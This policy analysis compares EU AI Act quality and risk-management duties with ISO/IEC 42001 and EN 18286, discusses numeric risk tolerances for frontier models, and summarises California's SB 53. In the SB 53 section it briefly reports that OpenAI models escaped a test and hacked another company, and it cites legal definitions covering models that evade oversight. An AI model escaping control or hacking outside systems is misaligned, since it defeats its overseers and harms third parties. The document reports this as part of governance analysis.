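An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data, testing, suppliers and information for users. The company compares its own choices with the list and records which controls it applies and why it leaves out the rest. Two companies may therefore hold the same certificate but have rather different safeguards. This flexibility is sensible in a standard for both hospitals and software firms, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell from the certificate which safeguards a company has.

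### What Articles 9 and 17 require

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are closer to medical device and machinery law than to ISO/IEC 42001. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the life of each high-risk AI system. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the AI system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights when used for its intended purpose. It must then estimate and evaluate those risks under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, add what it learns from monitoring after release, and take targeted measures against the risks it has found.

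Article 9 also sets an order for those measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and finally give users the information and, where appropriate, training they need. If a company could fix a hiring program that undervalues applicants with career breaks, it cannot simply warn employers about the fault. Each remaining risk, and all of them combined, must be acceptable. The provider must test the system before release against metrics and thresholds it defined in advance.

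Article 17 places this process inside a wider quality management system with 13 elements. The table pairs each element with the matching clause in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October 2025 draft of the European standard EN 18286.

| Article 17(1) | What the system must include | Clause in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A strategy for complying with the law, including how to handle changes to a system | 4.4, 9.3 |
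| (b) | Procedures for designing the system and checking the design | 8.3 |
| (c) | Procedures for development, quality control and quality assurance | 8.4 |
| (d) | Tests before, during and after development, and their frequency | 8.4 |
| (e) | The technical standards that the company applies, and its alternatives where it does not apply harmonised standards in full | 4.4 |
| (f) | Data management | 8.5 |
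| (g) | The risk management system from Article 9 | 8.1 |
| (h) | Monitoring after release | 9.4 |
| (i) | Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 |
| (j) | Communication with authorities, customers and others | 7.3 |
| (k) | Record-keeping | 4.5, 8.7 |
| (l) | Resources, including security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 |
| (m) | A framework of responsibilities for managers and staff | 5.3 |

The Act leaves the technical detail to others. The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* describes how legislators specify the safety outcomes and technical experts set the methods, which they can update as the state of the art changes.

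### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for a new quality management standard focused on compliance with the AI Act. The Commission normally prefers international standards, and the EU could have saved several years by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission concluded that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires.

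*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that international work on AI standards tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. For example, a bank's fraud program might wrongly freeze the accounts of 500 honest customers a year. The bank may regard this as a small risk compared with the fraud it prevents, but a customer who cannot pay her rent as a result will not. The brief also notes that a document containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, which rules out relying on ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 alone.

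The criticism is a little unfair to ISO/IEC 42001, which does require companies to assess the impact on people. The standard's weakness is that companies must take the results into account but set their own criteria for how much impact is too much.

Existing standards also omit some of what Article 17 requires. In *EN 18286*, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) find that neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 covers a strategy for legal compliance, the reporting of serious incidents or communication with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 offers controls for data management, but a company can choose among them. All three work for BSI, the British standards body, which sells training and certification, so they have a commercial reason to find that companies need something more. The gaps are easy to confirm, though, because a general international standard could hardly contain the reporting deadlines of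 an EU law.

Their slides are less reliable on the demand for BSI's services. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of most systems for listed high-risk uses, including hiring programs, assess their own compliance, but one slide suggests that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment.

### What EN 18286 adds

The most important change in EN 18286 is that it defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, rather than as satisfying customers. Under this definition, a hiring program that illegally disadvantages older applicants is a poor-quality product, even if employers are very happy with it and it sells well.

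Naderi and colleagues describe the standard as having two layers. Clauses 4 to 7 and 10 apply to the organisation and resemble ISO/IEC 42001, while clauses 8 and 9 apply to each product and are closer to medical device standards. The October 2025 draft shows this structure, although later versions renumbered some of the smaller clauses.

Under clause 4, the company identifies the laws that apply, decides which AI systems the quality management system covers, and writes a compliance strategy. It does not have to use official standards for every requirement. In one of the draft's examples, a maker of fall detectors could use its own method, provided it documents the method and shows that the method meets the law. The company must also control its documents, so that staff work from the current version and can trace who changed what. The draft requires the company to write the system's documentation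 for auditors, so companies may produce paperwork for inspectors that their own engineers never read.

Clause 5 makes top management responsible for policy and resources. Clause 6 covers planning, and the risk it deals with is that the quality management system itself will not work, for example because the company lacks the staff to run it. Clause 7 covers people, skills and communication.

Clause 8 covers a product from conception to documentation. The company translates the law into specific, verifiable requirements. It then checks whether the product meets its specification, and whether that specification suits the intended purpose. Test plans must set out the methods and the limits for an acceptable result before the company sees the results. In a hiring program, one limit might be the largest difference in error rates between men and women that the company will accept.

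Clause 9 covers the period after release, when the company monitors its products, manages changes and deals with faults. The company must report serious incidents without delay, and within two days at most if they involve critical infrastructure, ten days if someone has died and 15 days in other cases. It also sets criteria for choosing suppliers, monitors their performance and checks what they deliver, including training data and testing services. These supplier controls are one of the main advantages over the Code for a company that buys labelled data from one firm and safety tests from another.

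Clause 10 requires regular reviews of the whole system, and an extra review whenever an investigation into a serious incident finds the system inadequate. The draft makes a confidential channel for employees' concerns optional.

### What the presumption of conformity is worth

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. The European Commission cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Only a cited standard carries the presumption of conformity, which the Commission describes as shifting the burden of proof to the authorities. A company that follows an uncited standard still has to prove that doing so satisfies the law.

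The presumption covers only what the standard covers. Under the 2025 draft, it applies to the risk management system only if the company also has a system that complies with Article 9, and EN 18286 does not describe such a system in detail. The European Commission's standardisation request ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15, while EN 18286 is mainly about Article 17. This mismatch probably matters little in practice, because the draft lists Article 17 among the provisions it covers and the Commission later cited the standard.

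A separate draft, prEN 18228, covers the missing risk management process. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May 2026, so the standard for the whole quality management system was ready before the one for its most important part. Under the draft, a company starts with an AI system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. It identifies hazards, works out how each could lead to harm, and estimates and evaluates the risks. It then tests the system, reduces the risks in the order that Article 9 prescribes, and judges the remaining risks individually and overall. The company records the results in a risk management file.

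The draft explicitly excludes risks to organisations themselves, such as lost revenue or a damaged reputation, so it avoids the Joint Research Centre's complaint about international standards. But, like the Code, it requires a company to set criteria for acceptable risk without specifying an acceptable level.

### The Code and the two standards compared

The next table compares the Code with ISO/IEC 42001 and the October 2025 draft of EN 18286.

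| | The Code | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criterion | The company's own risk tiers, with a safety margin | The company's own risk criteria | Legal requirements, plus the company's own risk criteria |
| Release decision | Release only if the systemic risks are acceptable | Company checks its own release requirements, if it applies that control | Release only after the system passes validation for its intended purpose |
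| Document control | Numbered versions of the framework with reasons for changes; records of each model | Approval, protection and control of versions | The same, plus documents ready for authorities and kept for at least the system's lifetime |
| Supplier control | No general procedure; qualifications for outside evaluators | Optional control | Selection, monitoring and re-evaluation of suppliers |
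| Corrective action | Plans to remedy departures from the framework | Full procedure, from correction to a check on the remedy | Nearly the same procedure, plus notice to authorities and others affected |
| Internal audit | An assurance function inside the company | Required at planned intervals | No separate clause; audit results should feed into the review |
| Management review | Framework assessment at least every 12 months after release | Required at planned intervals | Required at planned intervals, and when an incident investigation finds the system inadequate |

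The Code is the only one of the three with a release rule designed for the dangers of the most advanced models. Both standards are stronger on the routines around the release decision. Surprisingly, the European draft has no separate clause on internal audit, the step at which the invented company discovered its missing test. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 would do these audits anyway.

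A quality management system is compatible with the Code's risk tiers and Model Reports. A developer could keep both and use the system to make sure that the tests behind them take place and that the results reach the right people. Whether any law should require developers to have such a system is a harder question.

### Why companies that only make models are left out

In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a version of the AI Act that required providers of foundation models, roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models, to have a quality management system. Among other duties, Article 28b told providers to establish such a system "to ensure and document compliance" with the article. Providers could experiment in how they met this requirement, which suggests that Parliament knew nobody had yet worked out what the system should look like.

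That duty was dropped in the negotiations with the member states. France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on foundation models. They got only part of what they wanted, since the final Act combines codes with binding rules.

EN 18286 has also become less directed at companies that only make models. The 2025 draft used the Act's general definition of a provider, which includes companies that develop general-purpose models. According to Naderi and colleagues, the final draft included a note that "provider" means the provider of a high-risk AI system. The scope statement in CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) is softer, describing the standard as "primarily intended" for organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service. EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, lists the published version with the same sentence. A company that only makes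 models is therefore not part of the primary intended audience, but it can still adopt the standard.

A general-purpose AI provider that adopted such a system would gain no presumption of conformity with its own duties. The Joint Research Centre's brief notes that the Commission's request for standards left out the duties on general-purpose models. The Act allows for harmonised standards on those duties, and lets providers rely on a code of practice until one exists. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying work on standards for models to test the Code first.

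There is a good argument for waiting, because standards work best when they record established methods, and the methods for testing frontier models are still changing. The Joint Research Centre also found that experts had trouble agreeing even on the scope of the standards for high-risk systems. But waiting leaves the developers of the most powerful models without the legal certainty that a maker of hiring software can now get, and the AI Office without a common baseline for how these developers should organise their work.

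### Models without an intended purpose

The main objection to extending these standards to models is that they depend on an intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use for which the provider intends a system, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. In the 2025 draft of EN 18286, the intended purpose shapes the product's requirements, the tests, the skills that staff need and the criteria for suppliers. The draft risk standard also ties acceptable risk to the intended purpose.

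A company can derive tests for a hiring program from the program's purpose. But a general-purpose model may write a poem, repair a database and explain a chemical reaction, and no single error rate is acceptable for all three tasks. The company could declare that its model is for "general assistance", but the draft also requires product requirements to be complete, unambiguous and verifiable. It is hard to see how anyone could derive such requirements from so broad a purpose.

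Barrett, Newman, Nonnecke and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, Berkeley, have tried to solve this problem in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI Systems (GPAIS) and Foundation Models*, which adapts existing guidance for developers of such models. They designed the profile for use with ISO/IEC 23894 or the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Under the profile, a developer identifies reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, instead of starting from one purpose, and asks whether any could have severe or catastrophic effects. It sets limits on the risk it will tolerate, has teams attack the model to look for weaknesses, and keeps track of important risks even when it cannot yet measure them. It returns to these steps whenever it decides whether to proceed with a major stage of development or release.

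The profile also divides risk management between a model's developer and the companies that build on the model. The developer is responsible for the risks it is better placed to assess or reduce. For example, a company that builds a hiring program knows which applicants the program will screen, and can test it for unfairness. But only the developer can examine the training data or remove a dangerous ability before anyone has access to the model.

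This is a good answer to the claim that risk management is impossible without an intended purpose, but it is less clear whether it makes a whole quality management system workable. An auditor can compare a hiring program with its stated purpose and see whether the company has tested the relevant functions. It is much harder to establish that a list of foreseeable uses is complete, because the list has no natural end. The profile is also voluntary guidance, so its users can exercise judgement where a certifiable standard would need a requirement that different auditors interpret in the same way.

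The objection is much weaker against the organisational parts of the standard. A company can control its documents, train its testers, check its data suppliers and find out why someone skipped a test without knowing what customers will do with a model. Naderi and colleagues reviewed each clause of EN 18286 to see what it could offer providers outside the high-risk category. They judged that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of the clauses and another 37% with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16%, which include the clauses on the strategy for legal compliance, have no content for these providers.

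These figures are one certifier's judgement about AI systems, not models, and counting clauses gives minor and central ones equal weight. More usefully, Naderi and colleagues conclude from them that such a provider could use EN 18286 as a management tool but not as proof of conformity. If quality means compliance with the high-risk rules, and those rules do not apply, then a certificate of quality "collapses toward an empty statement". A model developer would first have to define quality by something else, most obviously the duties in Article 55 and the risk tiers in its safety framework.

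### What it costs

In their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021), written for the Commission, Renda, Arroyo, Fanni and colleagues estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. If maintenance costs begin in the first year, the three-year total is roughly €407,000 to €544,000. A company that already has such a system, as most makers of medical devices do, would pay less because it can extend what it has.

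The same study estimated that meeting the Act's main product requirements, such as those on data, documentation and human oversight, would cost about €29,000 a year for one AI product. The researchers based this estimate on a standard cost model, which breaks each duty into tasks and multiplies the time they take by the cost of labour. The reference product cost €170,000 to develop, so compliance would add about 17%.

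Both estimates rest on a draft of the Act and predate EN 18286, so the researchers could not price the standard's actual requirements. Costs may have risen since then. In 2026, the European Union's legislators acknowledged that the delays that led to the postponed deadlines had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Half a million euros over three years could decide whether a start-up with ten employees enters the market. The sum is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a single training run, and lost time matters more. The hypothetical company now stops training at every doubling until it has a test result, which leaves expensive chips idle.

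## The view that tolerable risk should first be fixed in numbers

The Code and the European standards require each company to set its own level of acceptable risk. Some researchers think this level should first be expressed as a number, and that tests and safeguards should follow from it. They take nuclear power and aviation as their models. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires that failures which would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours. That is about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one plane. The regulator sets this limit and lets manufacturers choose how to meet it.

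### Why start with a number

Any company that releases a powerful model accepts some chance that the model will contribute to a disaster. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company that states no risk tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards. Suppose a company decides that a filter is good enough once it blocks most requests for help with malware. That decision settles how much extra crime the public has to bear, even though nobody has worked out the amount. Companies commonly leave their tolerance unstated. Researchers at SaferAI, where Campos and colleagues work, gave all twelve companies they assessed less than 25% for defining a tolerance (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

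Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, add that companies mostly ask whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that is. This can make a company too strict as well as too lax, since a dangerous ability does little damage if nobody who would misuse it can access it. A limit in deaths or dollars also lets a company compare different kinds of risk. If its rules allow a hundred times more expected deaths from hacking than from biological risks, it is probably spending its safety budget badly. Koessler and colleagues also share CSET's view that a limit set in advance is harder to relax just before a release.

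The two groups disagree about how binding the number should be. Campos and colleagues would have a company halt development if it cannot keep the risk within its tolerance. Koessler and colleagues consider today's risk estimates too unreliable for that. They would use a risk limit to help choose capability thresholds (test results that trigger safeguards) and then rely mainly on those thresholds.

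Both groups want regulators to set the limit eventually, but other industries have no obvious number to copy. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators accept a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death for an individual. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and the country. Some regulators use two limits. In British nuclear power, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Under such schemes, the operator must reduce any risk between the two limits until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

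A limit is also hard to interpret without knowing which risks it covers. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. An AI developer could raise the total risk it allows, without appearing to relax any limit, by splitting its risks into finer categories and applying the old limit to each.

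### From a tolerance to a safeguard

Campos and colleagues propose defining the tolerance as a probability, a severity and a period, such as a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. If severity is hard to express in money, the company can describe an event instead. Their example is a chance of at most 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

The company then builds a risk model that traces the path to that harm, as under the Code, but includes a numerical estimate for each step. Nuclear engineers do this with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

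The company derives two measures from the risk model. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, usually a score on a test of some dangerous ability. A key control indicator shows how well the safeguards work, for example how often attackers get past the model's refusals. The company links the two with a rule that if the risk indicator reaches one threshold, the control indicator must reach another. In an example that Campos and colleagues label as fictional, a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The company must then protect the model to the third level of a published security scale, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

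The risk threshold in such a pair is much like a risk tier in the Code, but here the company must use the risk model to show why the safeguard paired with that score keeps the risk within the tolerance. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third.

Campos and colleagues also describe the tolerance as a budget. A company that wants an excellent programming model can use most of its budget on the risk of cyberattacks, but then has less left for other risks. It can do most of this work before the main training run, when no release date is pressing. Campos and colleagues concede that nobody can yet establish the links between scores, safeguards and harm very rigorously.

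### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 50 groups a year attempt a certain kind of biological attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. If help from a new AI model raises the chance to 0.3%, the expected number rises to 0.15 a year, so the model adds 0.1 expected successes a year.

A regulator has set the tolerance for this addition at 0.01 a year, so safeguards must remove 90% of the addition. If the company wants a twofold safety margin, it aims for 0.005 and must remove 95%. The next table shows what happens if the company has misjudged the danger.

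| What is really true | Successes the model adds per year | Share that safeguards must remove | Share with a twofold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's estimate is right | 0.10 | 90% | 95% |
| The chance with the model is 0.5%, not 0.3% | 0.20 | 95% | 97.5% |
| The chance is 0.3%, but the model also attracts 50 more attempts | 0.25 | 96% | 98% |

A company that chose 95% based on the first row is still just within the tolerance in the second row, because its margin is exactly large enough to cover a twofold error. In the third row it exceeds the tolerance, with 0.0125 added successes a year.

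The control indicator also has to measure how many determined attackers fail, which is a much harder test than how many dangerous requests are blocked. A filter that blocks 95% of dangerous requests may still miss the target, because an attacker who tries 20 different requests, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, has a 64% chance of at least one success.

### Nine risk models of cyberattacks

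The most detailed attempt to fill in real numbers is about hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, ranging from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

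The probability that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the probabilities of success at each step. Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps, such as entering a network and moving through it, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. They assumed that one failed step ends the attack. In an attack with ten steps, raising the chance of success at each step from 80% to 90% raises the overall chance from 11% to 35%. Modest help at every step can therefore make an attack much more likely to succeed, and modest errors in estimating the steps can lead to a large error in the overall estimate.

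The researchers first used government data, security firms' reports and past cases to estimate each factor for a world without useful AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had asked eleven experts this kind of question about a single factor, a criminal group's chance of successfully developing and deploying malware.

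For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess, a range and their confidence in that range. They discussed the results in a workshop and then revised their estimates. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. Repeating this for the other eight scenarios was too laborious, so an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

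According to the risk models, the best AI of October 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur email fraud. An AI that could solve every task in the two sets would increase expected damage further. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios.

Expected damage fell in the remaining two, ransomware against large firms and state espionage. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools of the time would mostly hinder skilled attackers. It was also partly due to a flaw in the method, since the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which left out the rare, very costly attacks that had raised the average.

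The simulated experts were also a poor substitute for human experts in the one scenario where the two could be compared. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also estimated a much larger increase in total damage, in places more than ten times as large. But the human experts made mistakes too, and one apparently overlooked the starting value and gave a number of attackers with AI that was only a third as large.

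Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their risk models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders do nothing new in response. But the exercise is already useful for finding out which estimates matter and where experts disagree.

### What an experiment can supply

Some inputs can come from experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous questions, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff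 who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps, but no difference in success between the full groups was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. The uncertainty is large because so few people succeeded. For the central tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

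The invented example assumed a multiplier of three. Suppose instead, for illustration, that the trial's multiplier applied to the whole attack. At 1.4, the model would add 0.02 successes a year, and safeguards would have to remove half of them. At 2.6, it would add 0.08, and safeguards would have to remove 87.5% of them. At 0.74, the model would make attacks less likely and need no safeguards. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the upper end of a range as erring on the side of caution and the lower end as avoiding unnecessary regulation. A company that takes its safety margin seriously should start near the upper end.

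The result does not carry over to later models. In the trial, the AI models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and the wrong reagents, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised tools make fewer such errors. People are also learning to use AI better. The participants had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The 6.6% figure for people with only the internet is the most likely to remain valid, because it does not depend on any AI model.

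### Missing data, guesses and missing risks

The comparison with nuclear power is the weakest part of the case. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They point out that nuclear engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a reactor can fail, whereas general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. They also find no agreement on what counts as state-of-the-art risk modelling, although the Code requires companies to use it.

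Critics object first that there are no base rates, meaning records of how often such events happen. Murray and colleagues had this problem even with ordinary cybercrime, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Defenders of the method can point to the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which estimated the chance of a rare catastrophe by breaking it into smaller, observable failures. That is a fair reply for ransomware, where at least some of the steps leave records, but it is much less convincing for an AI that escapes human control, since there is no history of such an event to break down.

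Critics also complain that the method presents guesses as measurements. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) sets out the usual answer from risk scientists, which is to state a range, such as 25% to 50%, along with the strength of the knowledge behind it. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. A company that refuses to guess also still has to decide whether to release its model. These are good reasons to write the guesses down, but they give much weaker support for letting the guesses determine whether a model is released.

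In a companion study to the laboratory trial, for example, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, and their estimate for the AI group was about five times too high. This error was on the cautious side, but future forecasts could underestimate the risk.

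A binding limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, as Koessler and colleagues note. One remedy is to bring in outside assessors and have different people estimate each step, so that nobody can easily skew the total. A regulator could also make its own estimate.

Some risks never enter the calculation. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot handle an entirely new kind of attack. Campos and colleagues would update the risk models whenever open-ended testing turns up a new danger. This would add some of the missing risks, but the total would still cover only dangers someone has thought of. A twofold safety margin does little for the rest, because nobody knows how large they are.

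### Likelihood, severity and acceptance

Even with better data, people would have to agree on what to count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) identifies basic open questions at every stage of the process.

Likelihood depends on how one defines the event. If one conversation in 100 million leads to serious harm, the risk per conversation is tiny, but a service with a billion conversations a year would still average ten such cases annually.

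Whether a model meets a numerical tolerance also depends on the baseline. Many developers estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Ziosi and colleagues report that some compare a new model with human performance, and others with their own previous model or a competitor's. If the company in the invented example measured each model against the last one, ten models in a row could each add 0.009 successes a year and pass, since the tolerance is 0.01. Together they would nearly triple the rate, from 0.05 to 0.14. A fixed baseline would prevent this, but companies have not agreed on one.

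Severity is no easier to quantify. Murray and colleagues counted all harm in dollars, even for attacks on power and water systems that could kill people. This simplifies the calculation but hides a judgement about what a life is worth. Discrimination and other violations of rights are even harder to express in dollars. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can make an estimate look more precise than it is.

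It is also unclear how to combine separate risks into one decision. A model might be within its limits for cyberattacks and manipulation but slightly over its limit for biological risk. Some established methods accept a higher risk in one area if risk falls by at least as much in another. Under such a method, an AI company could offset a greater chance of a biological attack by helping hospitals repair their software. Ziosi and colleagues find little research on whether these methods suit AI, or on whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model.

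Setting a numerical limit on risk is even harder if regulators want to allow more risk for more useful products, because they then need to measure usefulness. Shipping regulators have used company revenue. Koessler and colleagues object that, for AI, revenue would miss many of the benefits of fundamental scientific advances.

### What record would settle the matter

Such estimates deserve more or less authority depending on how often they turn out to be right. Jackson and colleagues list the validation of risk models as an open question, and waiting for disasters is a poor way to validate them. The tolerance in the invented example allows one additional success in 100 years. If the true rate were ten times higher, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no additional successes in the first ten years.

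The forecasting record would have to cover smaller and more frequent outcomes: how many small firms suffer ransomware attacks in a year, what share of attempts succeed, how much an attack costs, how novices perform in the next laboratory trial, and how many skilled testers get past a model's safeguards within a week. Companies would register their forecasts, with ranges and dates, before releasing a model, and someone else would record the outcomes. Whoever did so would also need data on failed attacks, which the targets would have to share in confidence. Each forecast would also have to state what it assumes about defences, because a sound forecast would otherwise look wrong whenever hospitals improved their security.

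A few dozen forecasts would allow two checks. Experts' 90% confidence ranges should contain the true figure about nine times in ten, and the forecasts should beat a crude rule, such as assuming that next year's losses will equal this year's. If estimates for cybercrime passed both checks, it would be reasonable to halt a release based on them, as Campos and colleagues want. Estimates for biology would need their own track record. If experts' errors stayed as large as they were before the laboratory trial, regulators should treat the numbers as only one consideration among several, as Koessler and colleagues propose.

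## The view that companies should write, publish and keep their own frameworks

Forecasters can overestimate the results of a laboratory trial by a factor of five, so a legislature has reason to hesitate before it writes test scores and safeguards into law. Some legislators have concluded that the law should leave the method to the companies. Each large developer publishes a description of how it manages severe risks and must then follow it. The company chooses its own commitments, and the state punishes it for breaking them or making misleading statements.

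The Code also requires a safety framework but specifies much of its content. California's law, the first of its kind in the United States, mostly lists topics and requires companies to explain their approach to each.

### Why legislators chose disclosure

The main argument is that the field is too young for detailed rules. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recommends no particular policy but describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A disclosure law is one way to act before the science settles, because a company can replace a poor test with a better one without waiting for legislators to amend the law.

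Disclosure may also advance the science of risk management. Once every large developer has to publish its method, researchers can compare the methods and regulators can see which ones are worth requiring. The California legislature noted in its law that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient to protect the public. A company can abandon a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient, and a legal duty to keep the promise makes that harder.

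State senator Scott Wiener wrote the Californian law, known as SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected that her state's bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She negotiated a version much closer to California's. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI opposed it but changed its position in August 2026, after its models had escaped from a test and hacked another company. It then asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

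Scientific caution only partly explains why SB 53 prescribes so little. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and, for some AI, a "kill switch". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the law became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it. The immaturity of the science is a poor reason for dropping the audits, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised even if nobody yet knows which tests are best.

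### What SB 53 requires

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the final text of the law, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires every "large frontier developer" to publish a framework. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so the invented company that crossed 10^25 operations in March 2027 could still be far below it.

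The count includes later training as well as the original run. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 to improve the model's reasoning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. Developers with less revenue have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents, and they must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

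Catastrophic risk is narrower than the EU's concept of systemic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would not meet the definition, even though the losses would total $2 billion. The definition also excludes large-scale manipulation of voters, which the Code covers.

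The company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches

- the use of national and international standards and of industry best practice;
- thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and tests of whether a model has reached them;
- safeguards based on the results, and a review of them before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
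- outside assessment of the risks and safeguards;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- critical safety incidents;
- risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight;
- internal governance that makes sure staff carry out these processes;
- updates to the framework.

The law requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each item, which leaves the choice of approach to the company. A company could address the first item by explaining how it follows ISO/IEC 42001, but it does not have to adopt that standard or any other. It must describe its internal governance, but need not appoint a particular officer or committee. The law also sets no minimum for the thresholds or safeguards.

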